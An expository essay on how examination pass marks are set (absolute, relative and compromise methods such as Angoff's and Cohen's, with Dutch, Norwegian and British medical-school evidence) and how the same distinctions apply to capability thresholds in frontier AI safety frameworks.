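# Absolute, Relative and Compromise Standards: From Examination Pass Marks to AI Capability Thresholds

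## Absolute and relative standards, and what an AI capability threshold is

Standard setting is the branch of educational measurement that deals with choosing a pass mark, the score at which a candidate may, for example, practise as a nurse, fly an aircraft or move up a school year. There are two basic ways to choose it. An examining body can decide what a candidate has to know or do, and pass everyone who reaches that level, however many that is. Or it can compare the candidates with one another and pass the better ones. Compromise methods, the best known of which is the Dutch psychologist Willem Hofstee's, compute one pass mark from both kinds of judgment. The developers of the most advanced AI models now face a similar choice when they decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection against misuse and theft.

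The choice of standard in examinations affects many people. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite an estimate that about 30% of workers in the United States are in licensed professions, which usually require passing at least one examination to enter.

### Cut scores and the failure curve

The cut score, or pass mark, is the lowest score that counts as a pass. Some tests have several. In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie describe school tests with separate cut scores for basic, proficient and advanced work. A single cut score is enough, though, to show how absolute and relative standards differ.

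Suppose ten candidates take a test marked out of 100 and score 38, 45, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64, 70, 77 and 86. The failure curve, written F(c), gives the percentage of candidates who score below each possible cut score c.

| Cut score c | Candidates below c | F(c) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 2 | 20% |
| 60 | 5 | 50% |
| 70 | 7 | 70% |
| 80 | 9 | 90% |

An absolute standard starts from the left of this table, with the cut score. If the examiners decide that a competent candidate gets at least 60 marks, the cut score is 60 and F(60) is 50%, so half the group fails. If all ten had scored above 60, nobody would have failed. A relative standard starts from the right. Under the rule "the lowest 20% fail", the candidates with 38 and 45 marks fail, and any whole-number cut score from 46 to 52 gives that result. *Setting Passing Scores*, a 1996 teaching module by Cizek, gives another relative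 rule, which sets the cut score one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) below the group's average. Here the average is 60.6 and the standard deviation is about 13.7, so the cut score is 46.9 and the same two candidates fail. The candidate with 55 marks passes under both relative rules but fails under the absolute standard.

The reference group is the set of people against whom the examiners compare a candidate. In the example, it is the ten candidates themselves. *Setting and maintaining standards in multiple choice examinations* (Bandaranayake, 2008), a guide for medical teachers, defines a relative standard in the same way, with whoever sits that examination as the group. The group is therefore new each time, and a candidate has a better chance of passing when the others are weak. In New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test*, the measurement specialist W.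 James Popham instead describes the group as students who took the same examination earlier. Such a group can be kept for years, and a mark that depends on it stays the same until somebody replaces the group.

### Interpreting a score and choosing a pass mark

Textbooks often call absolute standards "criterion-referenced" and relative ones "norm-referenced", but the terms originally had a somewhat different meaning. The American psychologist Robert Glaser introduced criterion-referenced measurement in a 1963 article about what a score means. If a child gets 16 out of 20 single-digit additions right, one can interpret the score by reference to the skill (the child can do about four in five such sums) or by reference to other children (the child did better than 70% of the class). The criterion, in Glaser's sense, is the body of skill that the test covers, here single-digit addition, rather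 than the cut score. A criterion-referenced test need not have a cut score.

A pass mark can be absolute or relative whatever the type of test. For example, a teacher could set a relative pass mark on a criterion-referenced test by giving the addition test, which measures a well-defined skill, and passing the top half of the class.

The mix-up is easy to make because "criterion" sounds like a mark that somebody has to reach, as *Setting Standards*, a paper on school testing, points out. In 2014, half a century after Glaser's article, *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, published by the American educators' association ASCD, still attributed the idea's unfulfilled promise to four areas of confusion. "Absolute" and "relative" are safer and older words for describing pass marks. Cizek traces them to Leo Nedelsky, who in 1954 contrasted achievement "relative to his class or to any other particular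 group of students" with a standard that rests only on the instructor's judgment of what is adequate.

Margolis and colleagues, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, also distinguish the performance standard from the passing score. The performance standard is a level of ability described in words, such as "knows enough to prescribe safely". The passing score is the number that represents that level on a particular test. A pass mark can therefore be wrong in two ways. The number may not match the level of ability, which evidence can show. Or the level may be wrong for its purpose. Evidence about consequences helps to answer that second question but can't settle it, because people also disagree about how much weight each consequence deserves.

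### How judges arrive at an absolute mark

Absolute pass marks usually come from the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971 and which Margolis and colleagues say is the most frequently used in professional licensing. A panel of people who know the subject first discusses what a barely competent candidate is like. Each judge then pictures 100 such candidates and estimates how many of them would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates, as proportions, is the score that judge expects of a barely competent candidate, and the average over all judges is the recommended cut score. Cizek prints a set of ratings by 13 judges for a ten-question test. The judges' averages ran from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second. The overall average in the second round was 73.8%, so a candidate needs eight questions out of ten. (Angoff's main text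 had each judge decide whether one imaginary person would get each question right. The percentages, which nearly everyone now uses, come from a footnote.) The estimates are difficult to make, and Margolis and colleagues note that judges who qualified long ago may have lost their sense of what a beginner knows and so expect too much.

The panel's number is also only a recommendation. In Zieky and Perie's account, the judges produce a provisional cut score from the content of the test, and policymakers then adopt or adjust it. Policymakers must consider, among other things, whether it is worse to pass a candidate who deserves to fail or to fail one who deserves to pass.

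### Licensing a doctor and filling a fixed number of places

Measurement specialists broadly agree that licences and professional certificates should use an absolute standard. Bandaranayake's reason is that the public needs to know whether a doctor is safe, and a doctor can be safer than other candidates without being safe. If a whole year's candidates were badly taught, a rule that fails the lowest 20% would still license the other 80%. Specialists favour relative standards for examinations that must produce a ranking or a set number of passes. A medical school with 400 applicants for 50 places needs to select 50 of them, but 20 or 200 might reach a fixed mark.

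The preference for absolute standards in licensing rests on a view about which errors are worse. No test measures ability exactly, so some incompetent candidates pass (false positives) and some competent ones fail (false negatives). Margolis and colleagues note that society bears the consequences of false positives, while the individual candidate bears those of false negatives. Licensing bodies often consider an incompetent doctor in practice the worse outcome, and a purely relative mark offers little protection against it because nothing ties the mark to competence. An absolute mark also produces both kinds of error, but examiners can raise or lower it by considering the level of competence it requires.

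Under the professional guidelines for testing, licensing bodies should not consider labour-market conditions when setting a standard. But Margolis and colleagues report a 1989 finding by Jason Millman that these bodies often lowered their cut scores when there were too few practitioners to meet demand.

### What an AI capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which its developer, or a regulator, requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards reduce the risk from a model, and include filters against misuse and protection of its weights (its trained parameters) against theft. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Reaching a threshold can trigger closer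 inspection of the model and then stronger safeguards, and it affects whether the developer continues training or releases the model. Developers set the threshold in advance, much as examiners fix an absolute pass mark before the examination. The forum argues that decisions would otherwise be ad hoc, and that some safeguards take a long time to prepare.

A threshold can also be based on training compute or on risk. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is easy to count but only a rough proxy for ability. An efficiently trained small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the forum would use compute only as a first filter. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm directly. Aviation regulators set one when they choose an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per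 flight hour, but they have long records of well-understood failures, and AI developers have none. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. In February 2025 the forum found that capability thresholds were the most common type in developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out how companies will manage severe risks. Their weakness is that they leave out the circumstances in which a model is used, which also affect how much harm it does.

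In Kane's terms, "can give clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen" is a performance standard. A developer still needs something like a passing score, which is the test result at which a model counts as having the ability. The two objections to pass marks apply here too, because the test result may not match the ability, or the ability may be the wrong place to draw the line.

The wording of a capability threshold determines whether it is absolute or relative. "The model can help a novice make a biological weapon" is an absolute threshold. "The model can do more towards a biological weapon than models already available" is a relative one, with the available models as the reference group. That group might include every model on the market or only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On a test of 100 questions about the practical steps of making a pathogen, the absolute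 threshold might be 60. If the best available model scores 48, a new model that scores 52 crosses the relative threshold but not the absolute one. If the best available model scores 65, a new model that scores 63 crosses the absolute threshold but not the relative one.

People who work on AI risk often put the comparison in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, while a post-AI baseline includes the models already available. Even the absolute wording above implies a baseline, because "help" means help beyond what the novice could manage anyway with textbooks and a search engine. If the baseline is pre-AI, the comparison stays the same from year to year and the threshold is effectively fixed, but a post-AI baseline can shift whenever a more capable model comes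 out.

One word in a threshold's definition can determine which baseline applies. The Frontier Model Forum describes an approach in which the developer lists outcomes it will not tolerate and the ways someone might use a model to cause them, then tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable what another company's model already makes possible, so "uniquely" makes the threshold at least partly relative.

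### Passing an examination and crossing a threshold

A candidate wants to reach the cut score, because a pass brings a licence or a place. A developer has a commercial reason to want its model to stay below a capability threshold, because reaching it brings duties. Raising the cut score of a licensing examination from 60 to 70 gives the public more protection, though fewer candidates pass. But raising a capability threshold from 60 to 70 gives the public less protection, because models that score between 60 and 69 no longer need the extra safeguards. A licensing examination puts the public at risk when someone incompetent scores above the line, whereas a capability threshold does so when a dangerous model scores below it. A harmless model that scores above the threshold causes the developer unnecessary work and delay.

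A low test score is weaker evidence of low ability for an AI model than for an examination candidate. Candidates have every reason to show all they can do, but a developer has less reason to draw out everything a model can do when a high score brings extra obligations.

With a relative standard, the reversal also changes who benefits from a strong reference group. Strong fellow candidates raise the cut score and make the examination harder to pass, so a candidate would rather sit it among weak ones. Strong existing models also raise a relative capability threshold, but this helps the developer of a new model, which can then be more capable before any new duties apply.

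## What happens to a pass mark when the test or the candidates change

Most examinations have new questions and new candidates each year, so scores shift from one sitting to the next. Absolute and relative rules respond to these shifts in opposite ways.

### Fixing the mark or fixing the failure rate

An absolute rule fixes the cut score c and lets the failure rate F(c) vary. A relative rule fixes a failure rate f and sets c = F⁻¹(f), the cut score at which a proportion f of candidates fail.

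If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the absolute rule gives a failure rate of F(c) = Φ((c − μ)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The relative rule gives a pass mark of c = μ + zσ, where z is the point with a share f of that standard distribution below it. For a failure rate of 10%, z is −1.28.

Suppose the standard deviation is 10 marks in two years with different means. We can then compare a fixed pass mark of 55 with the rule "the lowest 10% fail".

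| | Mean 70 | Mean 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: cut score | 55 | 55 |
| Fixed rule: failure rate | 6.7% | 24.2% |
| 10% rule: cut score | 57.2 | 49.2 |
| 10% rule: failure rate | 10% | 10% |

The relative mark falls by 8, as much as the mean. Under the fixed rule the failure rate more than triples, and if the mean fell by another 8 marks, to 54, then 54% of candidates would fail. The rate climbs this steeply because a bell curve has few candidates at its edge and many near its middle, so each further one-mark drop in the mean puts more candidates below the pass mark than the previous one did.

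A relative mark also depends on the spread of the scores. If the mean stays at 70 but the standard deviation rises from 10 to 14, the 10% rule lowers the mark from 57.2 to 52.1.

### A harder test or weaker candidates

The mean might have fallen from 70 to 62 because the questions were harder or because the candidates knew less, and the scores could look the same in either case. The Rasch model, a common statistical model of test answers, shows why. It gives the probability that a candidate answers a question correctly as e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ)), where θ is the candidate's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the two, making every question one unit harder has the same effect as making every candidate one unit weaker. Yocarini (2019) points out in *Testing in Higher Education*, a thesis on Dutch university examinations,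 that an examiner who sees many students fail therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the mark.

The right adjustment depends on why scores changed. Suppose the candidates are as able as last year's but the test is 8 marks harder for everyone. Someone who would have scored 55 last year now scores 47, so the pass mark should fall from 55 to 47. If it stays at 55, 24.2% of candidates fail instead of 6.7%, and the additional 17.5% fail only because the test is harder. The 10% rule also gives the right result here, because it lowers the pass mark from 57.2 to 49.2, and a score of 49.2 now takes the same ability as 57.2 did before.

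Now suppose the test is the same and the candidates are weaker. The fixed mark is right, and more candidates fail because more of them lack the knowledge. The 10% rule lowers the pass mark from 57.2 to 49.2. About 31.5% of this year's group scored below 57.2, but only 10% fail, so more than a fifth of the group passes with scores that would have failed a year earlier.

| What changed | Fixed mark | Relative mark |
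|---|---|---|
| Harder test | Too high | Right |
| Easier test | Too low | Right |
| Weaker candidates | Right | Too low |
| Stronger candidates | Right | Too high |

A fixed number is the crudest kind of absolute standard. In Kane's terms, it holds the passing score constant while the performance standard changes with the difficulty of the paper. An Angoff panel tries to hold the performance standard constant instead. Its judges expect less of a barely competent candidate on a hard question, so they set a lower mark for a hard paper. The commentary *Overcome the 60% passing score and improve the quality of assessment* prefers a panel for this reason. It objects that a fixed 60% favours whoever sits the easier version of a test, and that a relative mark does not solve the problem because students' ability changes from year to year. But panels take time and money, and many university teachers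 set their pass marks alone.

Without a panel, the choice between a fixed and a relative pass mark depends on whether difficulty or ability varies more. If the standard deviation between years is 6 marks for difficulty and 2 marks for the candidates' average ability, a fixed mark will typically be wrong by 6 marks and a relative mark by 2. Burr, Whittle and colleagues similarly state in *Modifying Hofstee standard setting for assessments that vary in difficulty* that tying grade boundaries to the cohort's median should work where difficulty varies more than the ability of successive cohorts or the quality of teaching.

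A pass mark can also move by a fraction w of any change in the mean. Its error is then w times the change in ability plus (1 − w) times the change in difficulty. If ability and difficulty change independently, with standard deviations A and D, the typical error is smallest when w = D²/(A² + D²). With A = 2 and D = 6, the best w is 0.9, and the typical error is 1.9 marks, hardly better than the relative rule's 2. With A and D both equal to 4, the best w is 0.5, and the typical error is 2.8 marks, against 4 for either rule alone. Mixing the rules therefore helps most when ability and difficulty vary about equally.

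### Maastricht and Groningen

*A standard setting method with the best performing students as point of reference* (Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten, 2010) compared the results of two Dutch medical schools that used opposite rules for setting the pass mark. Maastricht set the mark one standard deviation below the average score, while Groningen required 60% on every test.

| | Maastricht | Groningen |
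|---|---|---|
| Rule | Relative | Fixed at 60% |
| Tests | 54 | 52 |
| Cut scores | 15% to 46% | 60% |
| Failure rates | About 17% | 17% to 97% |

Maastricht's steady failure rate is weak evidence of its students' ability. The rule would have failed about 15.9% of any group whose scores followed a bell curve, because that share always lies more than one standard deviation below the mean. But the rule also made the pass mark three times as high on some tests as on others. At Groningen, the average failure rate was 53%, and on at least one test almost nobody passed.

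*How can the examination failure rate be stabilised?*, a Norwegian study by Colberg, Vatn and colleagues, draws on the Dutch comparison. It reports that the two groups did equally well on a national test taken by students at six of the eight Dutch medical schools, although Groningen asked more of its students. It also reports that Groningen's students took on average a year longer to finish, and concludes that fixed marks waste public money and students' time. The equal results suggest that the difficulty of the schools' own tests explains much of the gap in failure rates. They are weaker evidence of waste, because the schools may have differed in other ways that affect how long a degree takes, and the extra study may have helped Groningen's students to keep up.

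*Relative or Absolute Standards in Assessing Medical Knowledge Using Progress Tests* (Muijtjens, Hoogenboom and colleagues, 1998) compares the two kinds of standard on the same scores, using eight years of results from Maastricht. A progress test tracks the growth of medical knowledge over a whole degree, so the score a student needs rises from one test to the next. Replacing the relative standard with an absolute one changed 6% of the decisions, with 2.6% going from fail to pass and 3.4% from pass to fail. The failure rate had been roughly constant under the relative standard, but under the absolute standard it ranged from 2% on one test to 47% on another. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out over the eight years, so the total doesn't show how differently the absolute standard treated students on particular tests. Muijtjens and colleagues attributed the swings to differences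 in test difficulty and called an absolute standard precarious.

### Cohen's method

Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten's remedy, now usually called Cohen's method, ties the pass mark to the scores of the best students. Average scores can fall because some students didn't prepare, but the best students are assumed to have studied the syllabus every year, so if their scores fall, the test was probably harder. *De cesuurmethode Cohen-Schotanus bij de opleiding Geneeskunde in Leiden*, an article by van Duijn, de Beaufort and van der Rijst on the method's use at Leiden's medical school, adds that the top group shows what students could achieve with the teaching they had. The method therefore also allows for flawed questions and for topics that the lecturers neglected.

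The cut score is G + 0.6 × (T − G), where G is the score a candidate could expect from guessing and T is the score at the 95th percentile, which 5% of the candidates exceed. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, G is 25. If T is 85, the cut score is 25 + 0.6 × (85 − 25) = 61. If T falls to 75, the cut score falls to 55. The method is still in use. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 120-question examination in the United Arab Emirates as a comparison for marks set by a panel.

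With the same correction for guessing, a fixed pass mark of 60% would be 25 + 0.6 × (100 − 25) = 70. Cohen's pass mark is 70 if the top candidates score 100 and lower otherwise. This leniency is part of its appeal to a school like Groningen. On the 52 Groningen tests, failure rates varied less with Cohen's method than with the fixed 60%, and its pass marks varied less than Maastricht's.

In the example, the top score fell by 10 marks and the cut score by 6. A 6-mark drop is right if everyone loses the same proportion of their marks above the guessing score on the harder test. The top candidates then lose 10 of their 60 marks above guessing, and a candidate at the old cut score loses 6 of 36. If everyone loses 10 marks instead, the new cut score is 4 marks too high.

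The inventors call this a compromise method, but unlike Hofstee's, it includes no judgment about an acceptable failure rate, and the rate can still be very high or very low. Van Duijn and colleagues report that the school at Leiden set no upper limit on the failure rate.

### Thirty-four Norwegian examinations

The medical school in Trondheim holds one written examination a year for most of its courses and has a fixed pass mark of 65%. Nobody failed the third-year examination in 2010, when the average score was 80.1, but 12% failed in 2015, when the average was 73.6. Nothing in the admission requirements suggested that the cohorts differed much, so Colberg and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the questions. In 2017 they published a recalculation of 34 examinations from 2010 to 2015, covering 3,779 papers, using Cohen's method and a simpler version of it.

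The simpler version, Taylor's 2011 revision, drops the correction for guessing and sets the pass mark at a fraction K of the score at the 90th percentile.

| Rule | Average cut score | Average failure rate | Standard deviation of failure rates | Range of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 65% | 65.0% | 5.2% | 4.2 points | 0–13.7% |
| Cohen's original | 62.3% | 3.9% | 3.7 points | 0–13.7% |
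| Modified, K = 0.75 | 64.7% | 5.0% | 4.4 points | 0–19.7% |
| Modified, K = 0.70 | 60.6% | 3.0% | 3.1 points | 0–10.4% |
| Modified, K = 0.65 | 56.0% | 1.7% | 2.1 points | 0–8.5% |

The fixed mark is best compared with the K = 0.75 version of the modified method, because their average cut scores are nearly the same. Failure rates varied slightly more under that version than under the fixed mark. They varied less under the other three versions, but those versions also lowered the mark, and failure rates close to zero have little room to vary. Relative to the average failure rate, the variation was larger under all four versions than under the fixed mark. These figures provide no evidence that tying the mark to the top students' scores corrected for test difficulty.

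They are not a severe test of the method either, because Trondheim had much less variation to remove than Groningen. With about 111 candidates per examination and a failure rate near 5%, chance alone would give the failure rate a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Some of the remaining variation comes from mixing early examinations, which more students fail, with late ones, which almost everybody passes. Colberg and colleagues concluded that the school could keep its 65% pass mark, and they recommended Cohen's method for schools where failure rates are very high or vary widely.

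In *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, McLachlan, Robertson and colleagues (2021) calculated how many candidates would have failed 26 examinations at a British medical school under several methods. Under an Angoff panel's marks, the failure rate averaged 15.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. Taylor's version of Cohen's method gave steadier failure rates with a similar average, 13.4%, and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Cohen's original method gave a higher average, 25.4%, and more variable rates, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points.

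McLachlan and colleagues objected that Cohen's method depends on the score of one candidate, at the 95th percentile, and devised a rule that uses every candidate's answers. If x% of the whole group answers a question correctly, they estimate that 12.3 × e^(0.021x) per cent of borderline candidates will do so. For a question that 70% get right, the estimate is about 53%. The cut score is the average of these estimates over all questions. Failure rates varied less under this rule than under any other method compared, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

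Steady failure rates can't show that a method sets the right mark, though, because a rule that always failed the lowest 14% would also produce them. McLachlan and colleagues' rule comes close to doing this, because its pass mark moves by roughly as much as the average score. They accept that the rule depends on test difficulty varying more than candidates' ability, which they think likely among medical students because medical schools select them so strictly.

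### Whether the best candidates are equally good every year

Questions that appear in two years' papers make it possible to test Cohen's assumption directly, because they provide a way to separate the test from the candidates. If the later candidates do better on those questions, they are probably abler. Homer and Darling (2016), in *Setting standards in knowledge assessments*, used 50 shared questions to link the fourth-year medical examinations of 2014 and 2015 at Leeds, which had 293 and 274 candidates.

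The score at the 90th percentile rose from 74.2% to 79.6%. On Cohen's assumption, this meant the 2015 test was easier and the pass mark should have risen by about 4 percentage points. But a panel that rated every question set nearly equal pass marks, 55.6% and 55.0%. A Rasch analysis using the shared questions supported the panel, as the two tests were of similar difficulty. Cohen's method would have raised the 2015 pass mark because that year's candidates were more able.

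The link between the two years was imperfect because the answers didn't fully fit the Rasch model and some of the shared questions had become easier or harder. Homer and Darling recommend using several sources of evidence instead of trusting one method. Still, an error of 4 points matters when a school is deciding about borderline students, and it appeared in the first pair of years Homer and Darling examined.

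In a conference presentation, Wan and Wan compared a panel's Angoff pass marks for five final-year papers at an Australian medical school with pass marks set at 65% of the score at the 90th percentile.

| Year | Angoff mark | Modified Cohen mark |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| 2019 | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| 2020 | 52.2% | 51.9% |
| 2021 | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| 2022 | 53.0% | 51.3% |

Wan and Wan found no significant difference in the number of students who failed, and they regard the closeness of the average pass marks, 52.9% and 51.7%, as encouraging. But the panel's mark and the Cohen mark moved in opposite directions from each year to the next. If both had followed the difficulty of the papers, they should have moved together. The panel may have misjudged the questions, or the top students may have differed between years. Five papers, with changes of one to three points, are too little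 evidence to decide between these explanations.

Nobody knows which mark was right in a real examination, so Yocarini simulated students whose true grades were known, on the Dutch scale from 1 to 10. The study compared Cohen's method with a fixed mark of 55%, after a correction for guessing. In the basic simulation, 400 students answered 40 questions with four options each. Yocarini then kept the pattern of answers the same but changed the true ability it represented. Cohen's method gave an average grade of 6.0 in every case, which was right when the true average was 6.0, half a grade too high when it was 5.5 and half a grade too low when it was 6.5. The fixed mark gave an average of 5.0 in all three cases, which was always too harsh.

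Cohen's method was usually more accurate on difficult tests, and the fixed mark on easy ones. In the basic simulation, Cohen's method passed more of the students who should have failed, while the fixed mark failed more of those who should have passed. Yocarini suggests that wrongly passing a student is the less serious error in a university course, because the student still has later tests to get through.

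The size of the top group also affects the cut score. Leiden used the average of the best 5%, and van Duijn and colleagues calculated what would happen with the best 1%. In one multiple-choice test, 350 students could get at most 48 marks. The best 19 averaged 39.4, which put the cut score at 28, and about 27% of the students failed. The best four averaged 42, which would have put it at 30 and failed 41%. Redefining "best" would thus have failed another 14% of the students without any educational reason. A larger group is less affected by a few exceptional students, but it includes more people whose preparation may vary from year to year. Researchers disagree about the best size. Taylor found the 90th percentile a better reference point than the 95th, whereas in Yocarini's simulations a top group of 5% gave more accurate grades than one of 10%. The method was less accurate in a class of 20,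 where the best 5% is one student.

### When the top group keeps improving

Cohen's pass mark is sometimes too high and sometimes too low when the top group's ability varies from year to year, but if the group improves every year, the errors all make the mark too high. Suppose the test stays equally difficult and most candidates stay the same, but the score at the 95th percentile rises by 2 marks a year from 85. The pass mark then rises by 1.2 marks a year, from 61 to 67 after five years. A candidate with 63 marks passes in the first two years and fails in every later one with the same knowledge, because the method adjusts for stronger top candidates as if the test had become easier. The pass mark stops rising at 70, when the top candidates get everything right, unless the examiners write harder questions.

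Other relative rules react differently, depending on who improves. If only the top candidates get better, the cut score under "the lowest 10% fail" stays the same. If everybody gains 10 marks, the cut score also rises by 10, from 57.2 to 67.2 in the earlier example, and a tenth of a much better group still fails. Maastricht's rule can even lower the pass mark when the best candidates improve. In the group of ten candidates from the previous section, the mark was 46.9. If the best of them scores 96 instead of 86, the average rises by 1 mark but the standard deviation rises by 2, so the pass mark drops to 45.9.

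A rising pass mark can suit a school that aims to keep pace with the best work students can do. It is harder to defend for a licence, because what a safe doctor needs to know doesn't change when the top students improve. A rising mark at least makes licensing more cautious, whereas a threshold set with AI models as the reference group would become less cautious as it rose, because a higher threshold means fewer safeguards.

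Hofstee's method limits the drift by setting the highest and lowest acceptable marks in advance. Another way is to keep the same reference group for later tests. Leiden did this for resits, where the candidates are few and most have already failed once. The school calculated the mark from the top group at the first sitting, converted it into a required percentage of knowledge and reused that percentage for the resit. This keeps the standard constant only if the resit is as difficult as the first test.

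### Measuring the difficulty of the questions

If examiners know how hard each question is, they don't have to infer it from this year's candidates. The Dutch progress test eventually began using known question difficulty. For decades it had used a relative standard, because nobody knew beforehand how hard a new paper would be. *The progress test of medicine* describes that standard as based on the mean and standard deviation of each year's cohort.

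In May 2022 the test became adaptive, so a computer now chooses questions according to how well a student is doing. Each student answers 120 questions from a bank of many thousands, and the organisers have already estimated the difficulty of each question with the Rasch model. iPTM's *Absolute standard progress test* (2023), a notice from the universities that run the test, announced an absolute standard from the 2023–24 academic year. The pass mark now depends on which test in the programme a student is taking. It is 10.93 for the fifth test and 26.15 for the tenth, regardless of who else takes part.

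This removes the main objection that Muijtjens and colleagues had raised 25 years earlier, that the tests varied too much in difficulty for an absolute standard. The method requires a large question bank and enough earlier answers to calibrate it, which a lecturer with one class doesn't have. Before the change, the universities' working group compared the new marks with the relative ones for the May 2022 pilot and every test of the following academic year. The group found that the two matched well and saw this as a reason to adopt the new marks, since they would preserve the level it had so far considered reasonable.

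## Whether an absolute standard can be free of norms

The Dutch universities checked their new absolute marks against the relative ones they had used before. In *Standards and Criteria* (1976), the American education researcher Gene Glass argued that every supposedly absolute pass mark either rests on a comparison with other people or is arbitrary. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* published a version of the argument in 1978, with several replies.

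### Glass's argument

Glass asked what reason an examiner has for preferring one cut score to another that is slightly higher or lower. The argument runs as follows:

1. Examiners have six ways to choose a cut score.
2. One of them takes the score from other people's results, so the standard is relative.
3. The other five all depend at some point on a choice that no fact about the subject or the candidates settles.
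4. Different choices produce very different pass rates.
5. Examiners should therefore give up cut scores and judge results by whether they have risen or fallen.

A relative standard can be hard to recognise. Arizona required pupils in their last year of school to reach "9.0 grade-equivalent units" in reading. This was the median score of ninth-graders in September, although it sounds like a description of what pupils could read. California was more open, and set the pass mark of its examination for leaving school early at the 50th percentile of pupils about to graduate.

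Glass uses the phrase "counting backwards from 100%" for setting a standard by assuming that everyone should know the material and then allowing for slips. One expert allowed 15%, while others allowed as little as 5% or more than 20%. Any such percentage also means little unless we know how hard the questions are. On one reading test, 88% of second-graders could pick out the word "girl" when they heard it, but only 56% could pick out "firm", although both words test the spelling "ir".

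More technical methods only postpone the choice. An examiner can look for the score that best separates people who hold a licence from people who don't, but then somebody has to justify the licensing body's standard. An examiner can also minimise the harm from wrong decisions, but somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a cut score of 55 wrongly fails 5% of candidates and wrongly passes 9%, while a cut score of 60 wrongly fails 10% and wrongly passes 4%. Both scores misclassify 14% of candidates. If a wrong pass is twice as bad as a wrong fail, 60 is better (a weighted total of 18 against 23). If a wrong fail is twice as bad, 55 is better (19 against 24).

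The last of the three looks for the level of mastery that leads to the best later results. James Block tried this with 91 eighth-graders, teaching groups of them matrix algebra until they reached 65%, 75%, 85% or 95% mastery. He concluded that 95% was best for learning and 85% for the pupils' attitude to algebra. To pick one level, somebody would have to decide how much attitude matters.

The remaining option is for a panel to judge what a barely competent candidate should score, as in the Angoff method. Glass doubted that a minimum level of competence exists. For any typing speed named as the minimum a secretary needs, some employed secretary will be slower. Toxicologists had already dropped a similar idea, the "minimal lethal dose", because no single dose kills all the animals of a species while a slightly smaller one kills none.

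A panel's pass mark also depends on the method it uses. In a 1976 study, eight judges set a pass mark for the same 180-question professional examination by two methods. In Nedelsky's method, they crossed out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate could rule out and assumed the candidate would guess among the rest. In Ebel's method, they sorted the questions by relevance and difficulty and estimated what share of each group the candidate would answer correctly. Nedelsky's method gave a pass mark of 46% and Ebel's gave 69%. Glass estimated that 63% of candidates would pass under the first and 7% under the second.

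Those pass rates assume a bell curve of scores, but results from real tests support the same conclusion. *Performance Standards* (Linn, 2003) cites a review by the measurement researcher Richard Jaeger of 32 comparisons between methods. In the median comparison, one method failed 2.74 times as many candidates as the other. Pass marks also vary with the choice of judges. When teachers, administrators and counsellors separately set pass marks for a North Carolina mathematics test, the strictest group's mark would have failed 71.1% of pupils and the most lenient group's 14.4%.

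Relative standards have no advantage here, because somebody also had to choose California's 50th percentile, and the 40th would have let more pupils leave. Glass's remedy was to judge changes in scores instead. Most people agree that a rise in reading scores is good and a fall is bad, but Glass conceded that somebody still has to decide how large a fall calls for action. A licensing body also cannot use improvement as its standard when it has to decide about one candidate today.

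### The replies of 1978

Popham accepted that standards depend on judgment but denied that they have to be capricious, and most specialists adopted this reply. "Arbitrary" can mean that a decision rests on somebody's judgment, or that nobody thought about it properly. A legislature can give good reasons for setting the voting age at 18, although no fact about young people rules out 17. Block gave a similar reply.

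Ronald Hambleton added that differences between methods don't make them invalid, because each method defines mastery differently and the differences are predictable. Nedelsky's method, for example, can't give a borderline candidate a chance between 50% and 100% of answering a question correctly. Judges are reluctant to say 100%, so they often choose 50%, which lowers the pass mark. Shepard's 1980 review of the debate, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, rejected this defence because a school board choosing a method usually can't see, as a measurement expert can, that the methods define competence differently.

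Popham, Hambleton and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. If somebody is going to pass or fail people anyway, a test with a debatable cut score may lead to better decisions than no test. Shepard added the conditions that the decisions must be unavoidable and that the benefits of the standard must outweigh the harm from its errors. Licensing can meet the first condition, but a report on how well schools are doing doesn't need a pass mark. In the blog post *Cut scores and democracy*, Sherman Dorn objects to defending cut scores by their good effects on schools, because he thinks this excuses poor technical work and amounts to reforming a public institution by deception.

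Shepard also pointed out that setting the pass mark carefully doesn't refute Glass, because candidates just above and just below it are still almost indistinguishable.

### No true cut score

Early specialists often treated the cut score as a quantity to estimate, like the average height of a population. On that view, a right answer exists and a better method comes closer to it. Cizek reports that more and more specialists abandoned this view after the debate. Jaeger wrote in 1989 that a right answer "does not exist, except, perhaps, in the minds of those providing judgment". Linn quotes Michael Zieky, who likewise denied that enough people using the right method would find a "true" standard.

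Cizek compares standard setting to due process in law, and defines it as properly following a prescribed, rational system of rules to produce a number. On this view, examiners defend a pass mark by showing that they had a rational procedure, applied it consistently and can describe it openly.

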